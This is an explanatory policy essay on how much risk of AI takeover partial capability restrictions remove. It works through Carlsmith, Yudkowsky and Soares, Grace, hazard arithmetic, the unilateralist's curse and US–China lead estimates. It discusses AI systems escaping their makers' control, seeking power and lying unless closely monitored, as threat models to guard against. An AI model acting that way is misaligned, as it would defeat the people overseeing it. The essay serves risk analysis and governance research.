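# How much risk is removed when only some AI developers restrict capabilities

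## The question and the two answers to it

A capability restriction limits how capable a developer's AI systems become or how fast they improve. The developer may accept the limit itself, or a government may impose it. People who propose such limits worry mainly about systems that would outperform human experts, act on plans of their own and escape their makers' control. Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build such systems, and a restriction may bind all of them, a few, or only one. Coverage refers to which developers a restriction binds and how much of the capability that matters they account for. If coverage is partial, how much danger does the restriction remove?

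Restrictions come in three main kinds, and *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes a version of each for American companies. First, a developer can stop training stronger models. The group would enforce this by making companies use all their compute (computing power) to run existing models for outside customers, which leaves none for training. Second, a developer can keep training but not use its models for certain work. In the group's version, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research, so the newest systems would not speed up the design of their successors. Third, a developer can limit the compute it uses for capability research. In the group's example, at least 70% of compute serves customers, at least 25% goes to safety research with published results, and about 5% remains for making models more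 capable.

In the project's modelling, the nine-month rule allows faster progress than the compute shares while AI systems are weak and slower progress once they are strong. The project prefers the delay to come later, when the danger is greater and better AI systems are available to help with safety research. It calls this approach pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without necessarily halting it.

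### Carlsmith on limiting capabilities

The question of coverage grows out of the narrower question of how to keep a single powerful system from doing harm. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) examines the argument that AI might permanently disempower humanity. It focuses on systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion, that plan in pursuit of objectives, and that understand the world well enough to see how power would serve those objectives. Carlsmith calls such a system practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if problems with its objectives do not cause it to seek power in unintended ways on any input it will in fact receive. A system can meet that standard even if its objectives would be dangerous in some other setting, as long as it never encounters that setting.

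Developers can try to meet the standard by shaping a system's objectives, capabilities or circumstances. Limiting capabilities helps because people can predict and correct a weaker system more easily. A weaker system would also find power harder to get and keep, so it has more reason to cooperate. A developer might build a specialist that is good at medical research and bad at hacking, or stop a system from acquiring new abilities while in use. Controlling circumstances means removing options, for instance by cutting the internet connection, or changing incentives, for instance by monitoring the system closely enough that it gains nothing by lying. In a talk the following year, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith thought such tools might have useful applications but called them "dicey" to rely on as capabilities grow.

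Carlsmith's main doubt about capability limits is that other developers will probably have strong incentives to scale up the most advanced systems. Safety strategies that cannot scale competitively, he writes, "risk obsolescence as state of the art capabilities advance." The limited system remains as safe as before, but more powerful ones now exist elsewhere. He sees one possible solution in using limited systems to discover safety methods that work at higher capability. This might fail, since those systems may not produce an adequate plan either, and developers might then build stronger ones until they can no longer control them.

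The problem grows with the number of developers. Even if most are careful, some plausibly won't be. Those who put less effort into safety may also advance faster and end up with the most powerful systems. Safer methods can require more resources or reduce performance, which Carlsmith calls an alignment tax, and without strong coordination this puts careful developers at a competitive disadvantage.

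Carlsmith argues that a capability limit can make one system safe in practice. It keeps the world safe only if the other developers able to build dangerous systems also accept limits, or if someone finds a safety method that doesn't depend on them. Saying that limits "risk obsolescence" is a weaker claim than saying they "achieve nothing", and Carlsmith is also cautious about the argument that competition erodes safety. He notes that drug companies race to be first too, without a general collapse in safety standards.

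### The all-or-nothing answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, hold that restrictions on superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at essentially everything, will be enough only if they cover nearly every developer. The central claim of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quoted in The Decoder's article of the same name, is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they conclude that a ban needs monitoring and strict enforcement, by military force if a country goes ahead anyway.

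That conclusion takes more than the claim in the title. It needs four premises:

- One superintelligence outside human control, built anywhere, is enough to kill everyone.
- No developer is close to being able to control one, so it makes no difference whether a careful or a careless developer gets there first.
- If some developers stop, others will reach superintelligence anyway.
- The delay in between is too short for anyone to solve the safety problem.

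In a *Time* article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Yudkowsky wrote that the field had taken more than sixty years to get from the first notion of AI to the systems of that time, and that making superhuman AI safe could very reasonably take at least half as long. A six-month pause is very short by comparison. In the supplement, he and Soares say that eighty years "might well be enough". They too value a ban for the time it would give, but they disagree with advocates of partial restriction about how much time safety needs and how little of it a partial ban would provide.

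Whether one system would be enough is a separate dispute, and the value of coverage can be worked out either way. The other three premises bear directly on partial restriction, and each could be partly false. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves see some value in small steps. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, another page of the supplement, they recommend kill switches in AI chips as a cheap measure that does not solve the problem but could help in marginal cases, where the risk is already almost negligible.

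In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, their MIRI colleagues Barnett and Scher (2025) compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and find all but a coordinated halt unacceptably dangerous. They still distinguish degrees of risk, rating the risk of losing control of AI as low under a halt, high under an American crash programme or light regulation, and middling if states slow one another down through threats of sabotage. They also list how international a halt needs to be, and on what time scale, as an open research question.

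### The answer that each abstention helps

Katja Grace (2022) stated the opposite view early, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She wrote that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down. She suspected that they habitually treated every force as either zero or unlimited, so that a delay that cannot last forever counted as no delay, and a regulation that misses one dangerous project counted as worthless. She replied that real things usually come down to finite quantities. She acknowledged that her diagnosis might be unfair, and she had no strong view on whether anyone should try to slow AI research, only a first-pass "probably".

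The view that each abstention helps depends on three assumptions of its own: that risk comes in degrees, so fewer or slower projects mean less risk; that other developers do not fully make up for the one that steps back; and that some of the time or effort freed goes into making AI safer.

On the second of these, Grace argues that the economic incentive to pursue a technology is weaker than people assume. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Many countries have held back from cloning humans without, to her knowledge, any explicit agreement between them. These are good examples of delays in pursuing valuable technologies. But nearly everyone has abstained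 from human cloning, so it is better evidence of how wide coverage can arise without a treaty than of what a lone abstainer achieves.

Grace also questions whether rivals are in an arms race at all. She sets up a game between two players who each decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In a "suicide race" any building at all destroys everything, at a cost of ten units to each player. Her third game lies halfway between, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. The payoffs to one player are:

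| Game | Neither builds | Only this player builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arms race | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| Suicide race | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |
| 50% chance of doom | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |

Regardless of what the rival does, a player does better by building in the arms race and by not building in the suicide race. At a 50% chance of doom, the best move is to do what the rival does, so mutual restraint is stable once each side expects it of the other. If only the chance of doom changes, the game is an arms race below 45%, matching the rival is best between 45% and 90%, and nobody gains by building above 90%. The payoffs are invented, as Grace says, and players act on the risk they perceive, which may differ from the actual risk.

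In another of her models, one player can divide its effort between safety and speed, while its rival puts everything into speed. Unsafe AI carries a 7% chance of doom, and the careful player cannot finish first if it puts all its effort into safety. It should still do so, because half of its safety work carries over to the rival, and making the likely winner safer is worth more than a chance of winning. This result depends heavily on the carry-over, since dropping out of the race would achieve nothing in this model if none of the safety work reached the rival.

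### Leaders, followers and hazard

The frontier is the highest AI capability that any developer has reached at a given time. The leader is the developer or country at the frontier, and a follower is one behind it. The gap between them has two measures. The raw lead is how many months ago the leader was where the follower is now, and the catch-up time is how many months the follower would need to reach the leader's current level if the leader stopped today. The AI Futures Project estimates that the American raw lead over China is four to eight months and the catch-up time is about a year. The catch-up time is longer because much Chinese progress comes from learning from American models and algorithms, and American developers would produce nothing new to learn from if they stopped.

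Hazard is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Cumulative hazard is hazard added up over time, and a cumulative hazard H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). In the project's illustrative figures, going at full speed from AI that automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. That corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39, or about 0.077 a month if spread evenly.

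If a restriction halves the hazard in every month and the period stays the same length, cumulative hazard falls to 0.69 and the probability of takeover falls to 50%, which is only a third lower than before. The size of the reduction depends heavily on the starting probability. The same halving would lower a 10% probability, close to the figure Carlsmith moved to in 2022, to about 5%, but would lower a 99% probability only to 90%. Part of the disagreement between the two answers is about this starting probability.

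### Three meanings of "reducing risk"

The strictest meaning is a lower final probability, that is, a smaller chance that the catastrophe ever happens.

A restriction can delay a catastrophe without making it less likely. In the 75% example, suppose a restriction halves the monthly hazard but doubles the dangerous period to 36 months. Cumulative hazard is still 1.39 and the final probability is still 75%, but the chance that the catastrophe has happened by 18 months falls from 75% to 50%. People get more years of life in expectation, and governments get more time to change course. Grace lists the objection that slowing AI is futile because everyone will probably just die a few years later. That objection has force only if nothing useful happens in those years.

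Some people take reduced risk to mean a smaller gap between what AI systems can do and how well anyone can control them. Delay can lower the final probability of catastrophe mainly by narrowing this gap. Delay does not guarantee a narrower gap, since a company could pause training and do no safety work. A company could also narrow the gap without delay by spending more on safety. A restriction on one developer can therefore postpone a catastrophe without making it less likely, or make that developer's systems safer while other developers continue to advance the frontier.

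How much risk a partial restriction removes depends on how much danger each developer contributes and how those dangers combine. It also depends on whether the restricted developers are the ones setting the frontier, how many months later the most capable systems would arrive without them, and what people would do with those months. Rivals may respond by slowing down too, carrying on as before or speeding up. Restraint could also add to the danger, for example by handing the lead to someone less careful. The same considerations apply to one company acting alone, a national law and an international agreement, though the results may differ widely.

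## Adding up the risks from separate developers

Simple arithmetic can suggest that if half of all AI developers stopped, about half of the risk would go away, or hardly any of it. In the comments on *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the post's author estimated that with three to ten frontier developers, each naively accounts for between a third and a tenth of the total risk. A commenter replied with an example in which the third developer adds less than three percentage points to a risk of almost 90%. The author conceded that the naive sum was too simple, but said it works better when the risk is small.

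The calculations behind the two answers are easier to follow if we assume that when one developer stops, the others carry on as before and on the same schedule. In practice, rivals may react, and any delay may be useful in itself.

### Independent risks

Let pᵢ be the probability that developer i causes a catastrophe if it goes ahead. Suppose also that these risks are independent, so that one developer's failure tells us nothing about the others. The world comes through only if every developer avoids catastrophe. Developer i does so with probability 1 − pᵢ, and for independent events these probabilities multiply. The probability P that at least one developer causes a catastrophe is therefore:

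P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ) = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

If ten developers each have an independent 2% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18.3%. If five of them abstain, it falls to 9.6%, a reduction of nearly half. If each developer's chance is 50%, the combined chance is 99.9%, and five abstentions reduce it only to 96.9%.

The difference arises because the developers' risks overlap. When developer i stops, the total risk falls by pᵢ, its own probability of causing a catastrophe, multiplied by the probability that no other developer would cause one. If ten developers each have a 2% risk, stopping one removes 2% × 83%, or about 1.7 percentage points. If each has a 50% risk, stopping one removes 50% × 1/512, or about a tenth of a point. A developer at 50% is far more dangerous, but stopping it removes much less risk because at least one of the other nine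 would almost certainly cause a catastrophe anyway.

If half of a group of equally risky developers stops, the fraction of the risk that remains is 1/(1 + s), where s is the probability that the other half gets through safely. This follows because the risk was 1 − s² before and is 1 − s afterwards. About half the risk remains when s is close to 1, and nearly all of it when s is close to 0. With ten developers at 10% each, five abstentions reduce the risk from 65% to 41%, which removes a little over a third of it.

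### The same sums in cumulative hazard

Cumulative hazards are easier to work with because they add across independent developers. The economist Li Gan uses this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models three competing AI companies. In the model, a catastrophe at any company destroys what all three stand to gain, and when the companies behave alike, each contributes a third of the industry's cumulative hazard. At the AI Futures Project's 75% risk, the total is 1.39 and each company's part is 0.46, which by itself would mean a 37% risk.

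Gan treats 75% as the upper end of a range and 25% as a cautious lower case, and notes that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%. Here is what successive abstentions do from several starting points, with 99% added for readers closer to Yudkowsky and Soares:

| All three continue | Two continue | One continues | None continues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 6.8% | 3.5% | 0% |
| 25% | 17.5% | 9.1% | 0% |
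| 75% | 60% | 37% | 0% |
| 99% | 95% | 78% | 0% |

When the total risk starts at 10%, the three abstentions remove nearly equal amounts: 3.2, 3.3 and 3.5 percentage points. When it starts at 75%, they remove 15, 23 and 37 points. The last company to stop reduces the risk most, although it gives up no more than the others.

Part of this depends on what one counts. In the 75% case, the probability of survival rises from 25% to 40%, then 63%, then 100% as the companies stop one by one. Each step multiplies it by about 1.6, so the first company to stop improves humanity's chance of survival by the same proportion as the last, even though it removes only a fifth of the risk rather than a third.

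Stopping a company can remove less risk than its probability of causing the catastrophe. By symmetry, each of the three companies has a 25% chance of being the one that causes it. Stopping one lowers the total risk by only 15 percentage points, because in the other 10 another company would have caused a catastrophe anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, applies the same accounting to countries. It counts for each country only the catastrophes that country would cause first. These shares add up to the global probability, unlike the countries' stand-alone probabilities. In the paper's main example, the leader's own risk is 75%, and the global risk is 80% when a follower six months behind races too. The formula above implies that the follower's own risk is about 20% over the same period, so adding the two stand-alone risks would give 95% instead of 80%.

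Gan's main version of the company model keeps total hazard the same however many companies there are, as long as they all behave alike. This isolates the effect of competition, but Gan says it does not estimate how much risk an extra developer would add. The table follows a variant in which each company carries a fixed amount of hazard, so a fourth identical company would raise the total risk from 75% to 84% if none of them changed course. The variant suits a developer that stops outright, but not one whose chips and staff move straight to a competitor, because much of the hazard would move with them.

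### When the risks share a cause

The risks from different developers are probably not independent, because the leading developers train similar systems by similar methods. Alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intend, could turn out to be hard for all of them or manageable for all of them.

In the extreme case, all the developers' risks have the same cause. Suppose there is a 30% chance that alignment is so hard that anyone who builds a powerful system fails, and otherwise no one fails. Each of ten developers then has a 30% risk, and the total risk is also 30%. It stays at 30% if nine of them stop, and drops to zero only if all ten do. If the risks were independent, the total would be 97%, and it would fall to 83% if five developers stopped. A shared cause therefore makes the total risk much smaller, but it also reduces how much of that risk a partial restriction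 can remove.

Most people's beliefs probably lie somewhere between these cases. If there is still a 30% chance that everyone fails, and otherwise each of the ten developers has an independent 2% risk, the total risk is 0.30 + 0.70 × 18.3%, or 42.8%. It falls to 36.7% with five developers left, 31.4% with one left, and zero with none left. The first nine abstentions therefore remove about 11 points in total, and the tenth removes about 31. Removing 11 points matters a great deal when the harm is human extinction, but it is only about a quarter of the total risk, even though nine of the ten developers have abstained.

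Yudkowsky and Soares hold a version of the shared-cause view in which the chance that everyone fails is close to 100%, which is why they are so concerned about the last holdout. A critic defending partial bans has to dispute that number or point to the value of the delay, because showing that there are many developers does not answer their argument.

A partial restriction can also achieve little because the first developer to reach superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone. In the commenter's example on LessWrong, each of three developers is 80% likely to reach superintelligence and has a 10% chance of aligning it well enough. If the first to reach it has aligned it, its system prevents dangerous ones from appearing later. The risk is therefore 90% of the probability that anyone reaches superintelligence, which comes to 89% with three developers, 86% with two and 72% with one.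 If each developer were certain to reach it, the risk would be 90% in all three cases.

Under what Gan calls first-arrival closure, danger from every developer ends once the first one completes the takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts at almost everything. Under independent closure, each developer's danger lasts until that developer completes the period itself. Gan uses first-arrival closure as the baseline and suggests that the first developer to finish might end the danger through some defensive intervention, but calls this an assumption, not a result. If the commenter's three developers, each with a 72% risk, could not protect the world from one another, the total risk would be 98%, or 92% if one abstained. First-arrival closure gives a lower total and makes the reduction from the first abstention about half as large.

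### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Economists describe these patterns more generally with the idea of a public good, which is something everyone can enjoy and nobody uses up, such as a stable climate. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to AI. Each developer pays for its own safety measures but everyone benefits, so each is tempted to rely on the others, and together they do too little to make AI safe.

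How much one contributor matters depends on how the contributions combine. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases. In the sum case, contributions add up, as donations do. In the weakest-link case, the smallest contribution determines the result, as on a low-lying island where each citizen builds a stretch of dike and the sea comes in at the lowest point. In the best-shot case, the largest contribution determines the result, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success serves everybody. Hirshleifer found that people are less prone to contribute too little in the weakest-link case than in the sum case. An islander whose neighbours have built high dikes knows that a gap would waste all their work. People are more prone to contribute too little in the best-shot case, since a laboratory that expects another to find the vaccine can save its money.

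AI takeover looks most like a weakest-link problem if one uncontrolled system is enough to cause a catastrophe. The formula for independent risks is a softer version of this, because a careful developer can also fail. The blog post *Safety and performance with competing managers* models this by assuming that a developer that puts s units of effort into safety avoids disaster with probability s/(1 + s), and that the probabilities multiply. If one developer spends 9 units and another spends 1, they avoid disaster with probabilities of 90% and 50%, so the probability that neither causes a disaster is 45%. Two more units of effort would raise that to 46% if they came from the careful developer and to 68% if they came from the careless one.

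Others think takeover could be closer to a best-shot problem. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and a reader and one of the post's authors debated the best-shot question in the comments. The reader compared each project to a draw from an urn that holds both safe and unsafe AIs, and argued that a safe system arriving three months before an unsafe one helps very little, because destroying is easier than protecting. The author answered that a single responsible company could change the outcome by finding an alignment method and sharing it, or by producing experiments alarming enough to make every developer more careful. The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors. The author expected one good developer to outweigh one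 bad one for some years, but thought this could reverse once AI systems could design weapons capable of ending the world.

Both have a point, because one is about safety knowledge and the other is about control over particular systems. Everyone willing to use the best laboratory's safety discovery can copy it, but control over one system can't be copied to another. Proposals to restrict capabilities are mostly about the levels at which losing control of a single system might be enough for a takeover. At those levels, the weakest link seems the better description of takeover risk, unless the first well-aligned system really can police all the others.

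Misuse by people is a harsher weakest-link problem than accidental takeover, because the attacker chooses which model to use. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the most capable model that does not refuse. If nine of ten equally capable models have good safeguards, a determined attacker uses the tenth. Less determined people use whatever model is at hand, so the safeguards on the other nine still prevent some misuse. In an accidental takeover, nobody picks the most dangerous system, and any of them might be the one that fails. A developer that abstains while equally capable models remain available therefore does more to prevent takeover than to prevent misuse.

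Developers often judge their own releases by marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, finds that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify the baseline. It could be a world without modern AI, or one that already includes the riskiest models on the market. If it includes those models, a developer can truthfully report that its own model adds almost no risk, since a rival's model already offers the same help. If ten developers in turn each release a model that adds one point of risk to the existing total, the total rises by ten points, even though each developer can correctly report adding only one.

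### The most optimistic developer decides

So far we have assumed that each developer has a fixed probability of causing harm. But developers also decide whether to go ahead, and they judge the danger differently. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, examine what happens when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. Nineteen decide against it, but one judges that the benefits exceed the costs and cools the planet by releasing the particles.

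Their model has N agents who all want what is best for everyone. The step has a true value V*, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is V* plus an independent random error, and F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. An agent goes ahead if its estimate is above zero. If V* is negative, a given agent wrongly goes ahead with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the probability that at least one does so is:

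P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ = 1 − F(−V*)ᴺ

Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A single agent makes the mistake 16% of the time. The probability that at least one agent makes it is about 50% with four agents, 58% with five, and 82% with ten. The group goes wrong even though no agent in the model is greedy or biased, because the highest estimate determines whether anyone acts, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) explains that the winner may have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item at less.

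The formula has the same structure as the one for independent risks, but here it matters who abstains. If five of the ten agents drop out at random, the probability of the mistake falls from 82% to 58%. It stays at 82% if the five most worried drop out, because they would not have gone ahead anyway and the most optimistic agent remains. Voluntary restraint tends to come from the worried. Applied to AI, the model implies that a pledge removes no risk, however many developers sign it, if all of them already think the next step is too dangerous.

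The model overstates this. Its worried agents never build, whereas a real developer may fear catastrophe and build anyway, because it expects others to build or wants the profits. Such a developer removes some risk by stopping. Real developers also read much of the same evidence, so their errors are less independent than in the model. Each extra developer therefore adds less to the chance of a mistake.

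Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse when everyone must agree before something can happen. If a treaty takes effect only once every party has ratified it, the party most pessimistic about it can block it, even if it would be good for all. For AI, both effects make unrestricted development more likely, because the most optimistic developer can start building and the government most sceptical of a ban can block one that requires unanimity. A restriction that takes effect without unanimous agreement avoids the second problem, but its coverage is incomplete.

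"The Unilateralist's Curse" proposes a "principle of conformity", under which an agent should be less willing to act alone when several agents could each take the same step. In one version of the model, in which good and bad steps are equally likely beforehand, an agent should act alone only if it estimates the step's value to be at least 0.54 when there are two agents, or at least 1 when there are four. Agents can also defer to a vote or to an existing institution. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could settle the safety questions together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar produced guidelines in February 1975.

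*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, objects that people who acted without general approval have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues had already raised this difficulty, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of those with access presumably thought it wrong. They answer that the successes may be easier to remember, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some extra boldness helped. The record is also weak evidence about superintelligence, because nobody would be left to record a mistake that killed everyone. But the objection does show that the curse does harm only if the step is a bad one, and the developers most eager to build superintelligence deny that building it is bad.

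## Whose restraint holds back the frontier

Suppose three developers would reach a dangerous capability in months 18, 20 and 21, and some of them pause for six months. The capability first exists when the earliest developer reaches it, so a pause delays it only by changing the earliest date:

| Who pauses | New dates | First arrival | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 18, 20, 21 | Month 18 | – |
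| The third | 18, 20, 27 | Month 18 | None |
| The second and third | 18, 26, 27 | Month 18 | None |
| The first | 24, 20, 21 | Month 20 | 2 months |
| The first and third | 24, 20, 27 | Month 20 | 2 months |
| The first and second | 24, 26, 21 | Month 21 | 3 months |
| All three | 24, 26, 27 | Month 24 | 6 months |

In three of these rows, two of the three developers pause, and the delay is zero, two or three months depending on which two. The number of developers who pause is therefore a poor predictor of the delay.

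A pause can't delay the capability beyond the date when the next unrestrained developer reaches it. When the leader pauses alone, the second developer arrives in month 20 whether the leader stops for two months or six, so the last four months of a six-month pause add no delay. The delay each developer adds depends on who has already paused. If the developers join in order from the front, they add two months, then one, then three. If they join from the back, the third and second add nothing and the leader adds all six.

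### Followers that learn from the leader

The example treats each developer's date as fixed, but followers that learn from the leader slow down when it stops. Diffusion is the progress they make by copying, stealing or learning from the leader's work. One method is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from one of the leading American AI companies, accuses Chinese labs of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Because of diffusion, the AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, even if China makes no commitment to slow down.

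Gan works out how much longer a leader's head start lasts because of this. Let G be the gap in capability between leader and follower, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower then advances at speed a + δG. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at exactly that speed:

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, whereas diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever remains. Diffusion therefore fades as the follower gets closer. Starting from a gap of G₀, the follower draws level after T* months:

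T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

To compare this with the raw lead, suppose that the follower was keeping pace with the leader before the halt. Both were moving at speed a + δG₀, so the leader was where the follower is now G₀/(a + δG₀) months ago. If u = δG₀/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the time of the halt, then:

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is 1 if the follower copies nothing, and it rises as copying becomes more important.

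With a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, the ratio is 2. This requires u to be about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 3.9/4.9, or about 80%, of the follower's progress. The follower closes roughly a sixth of the gap in the first month after the halt, but it slows down as it runs out of things to copy, so it takes twelve months to catch up instead of the six it would take at its initial speed. After six months 31% of the gap is left, and after nine months 12%. By the end the follower is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

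The 80% figure is very sensitive to the raw lead. If the catch-up time is still a year, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress with a raw lead of four months, and 58% with a raw lead of eight. Nobody has observed these shares directly. Gan calculates them from the AI Futures Project's estimates, so they are only as reliable as those judgments.

### Slowing down without stopping

A leader can also slow down without halting. If it advances at a steady speed ν, the gap changes at ν − a − δG per month and moves towards a resting level:

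G* = (ν − a) / δ

If ν is at least as large as a, the resting level is zero or more and the follower never overtakes. If ν is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader completes the takeoff period first. To avoid being overtaken, the leader therefore has to match only the follower's own research, not the progress it makes by copying.

In the worked case, the follower's own research runs at about a fifth of the pace both developers kept before. A leader that halves its speed stays ahead indefinitely, but the gap shrinks towards 37% of its original size. If the leader then had to halt completely, the follower would catch up in just under seven months instead of twelve, so slowing down reduces how long the leader can later pause without losing its lead.

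In Gan's fuller model, compute grows and better AI speeds up research. At full speed the leader uses half its compute for capability research, but it can cut that share to about 0.86% and still stay ahead. The share can be this small because research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a leader that uses a hundredth as much still moves a tenth as fast. At a share of 0.5%, with a quarter of compute on safety, the follower overtakes the leader after about 20 months. At the minimum share the leader barely stays ahead, so it would have no time to react if the follower sped up.

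A slower research effort may not delay the frontier by as much as these equations suggest. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI, another leading American company, back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, it may be little or no slower overall. The leader would then give up less by restraining itself, but dangerous capabilities would arrive at about the same time as they would without restraint.

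### How far ahead the leaders are

Researchers can measure a raw lead by testing released models, but they can't measure catch-up time that way because the United States has never halted AI development and let China try to catch up.

The research organisation Epoch AI compares American and Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and compared it with the best publicly released American models (CAISI, 2026). Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and matched its results to those of older closed models, which only their developers can run (UK AISI, 2026).

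Other figures are judgments. The AI Futures Project explains its estimate only briefly. Anthropic, which wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and American models, gives one figure for the present lead and another for what such limits could achieve. Maginative's *Anthropic’s CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek’s Advances “Expected”* quotes an estimate that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave in early 2025.

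| Source | Figure | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | Chinese models 7 months behind on average since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 | Measurement |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind in April 2026 | Measurement |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 behind closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking skills | Measurement |
| Maginative, quoting Amodei | A DeepSeek model close to American models 7 to 10 months older | Judgment, early 2025 |
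| AI Futures Project | US lead of 4 to 8 months | Judgment |
| AI Futures Project | About a year for China to catch up if the US halted | Judgment |
| Anthropic | US "at least several months ahead" | Judgment |
| Anthropic | A lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the US closes the loopholes | Forecast that depends on policy |

The AI Futures Project's estimate that the American lead is four to eight months fits the measurements well. Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months does not conflict with them, since it describes a lead that new policies might create. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* argued that "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project estimates that a halt in the United States alone would use up the country's whole lead in about one year, the bottom of Amodei's range. The project thinks that making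 the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) says that the American lead is "nowhere near that long".

Converting scores into months introduces a good deal of error. According to Epoch AI (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by eight points on the index. Another Epoch AI dataset shows that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The frontier may have risen unusually fast in early 2026, or the difference between four and seven months may come from the timing of releases. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that models appear in jumps and rarely have exactly equal scores. Matching a follower to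 the next American model above or below it will therefore over- or underestimate the gap. scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines to both series and compare those.

Percentages can make the gap look even smaller. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports that the best American and Chinese models are only 2.7% apart in Stanford University's annual AI Index. The lag could still be several months, because the leader's progress over that time may have raised its score by only a few per cent.

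The gap also varies by skill and over time. The four to seven months that UK AISI found for hacking is narrower than the six to ten months it had found for earlier open-weight models. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, performed significantly worse on hacking tasks than the newest frontier models. Comparisons of public models also leave out systems that a company keeps for itself or shares with only a few partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The true American lead could therefore be longer than the lead in public models, or shorter if Chinese companies hold back more.

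Leads between American companies are less stable. On Epoch's index, OpenAI was almost six months behind the frontier's trend line in September 2024 and more than a month ahead of it by December. Google DeepMind ranged from seven months behind to slightly ahead within May 2024. A company considering a pause may not know whether it is the leader, particularly when its rivals have unreleased models. In the opening example, a developer that wrongly believes it is first could pause for six months without delaying anything.

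### Compute and the next developer in line

A developer's compute is a better guide to how well it could advance the frontier on its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including China's own chips. That is a ratio of about seven to one, and Parrack puts the American advantage at nine to one. China can't quickly close the gap with its own chips. Epoch expects Huawei, a Chinese chipmaker, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026.

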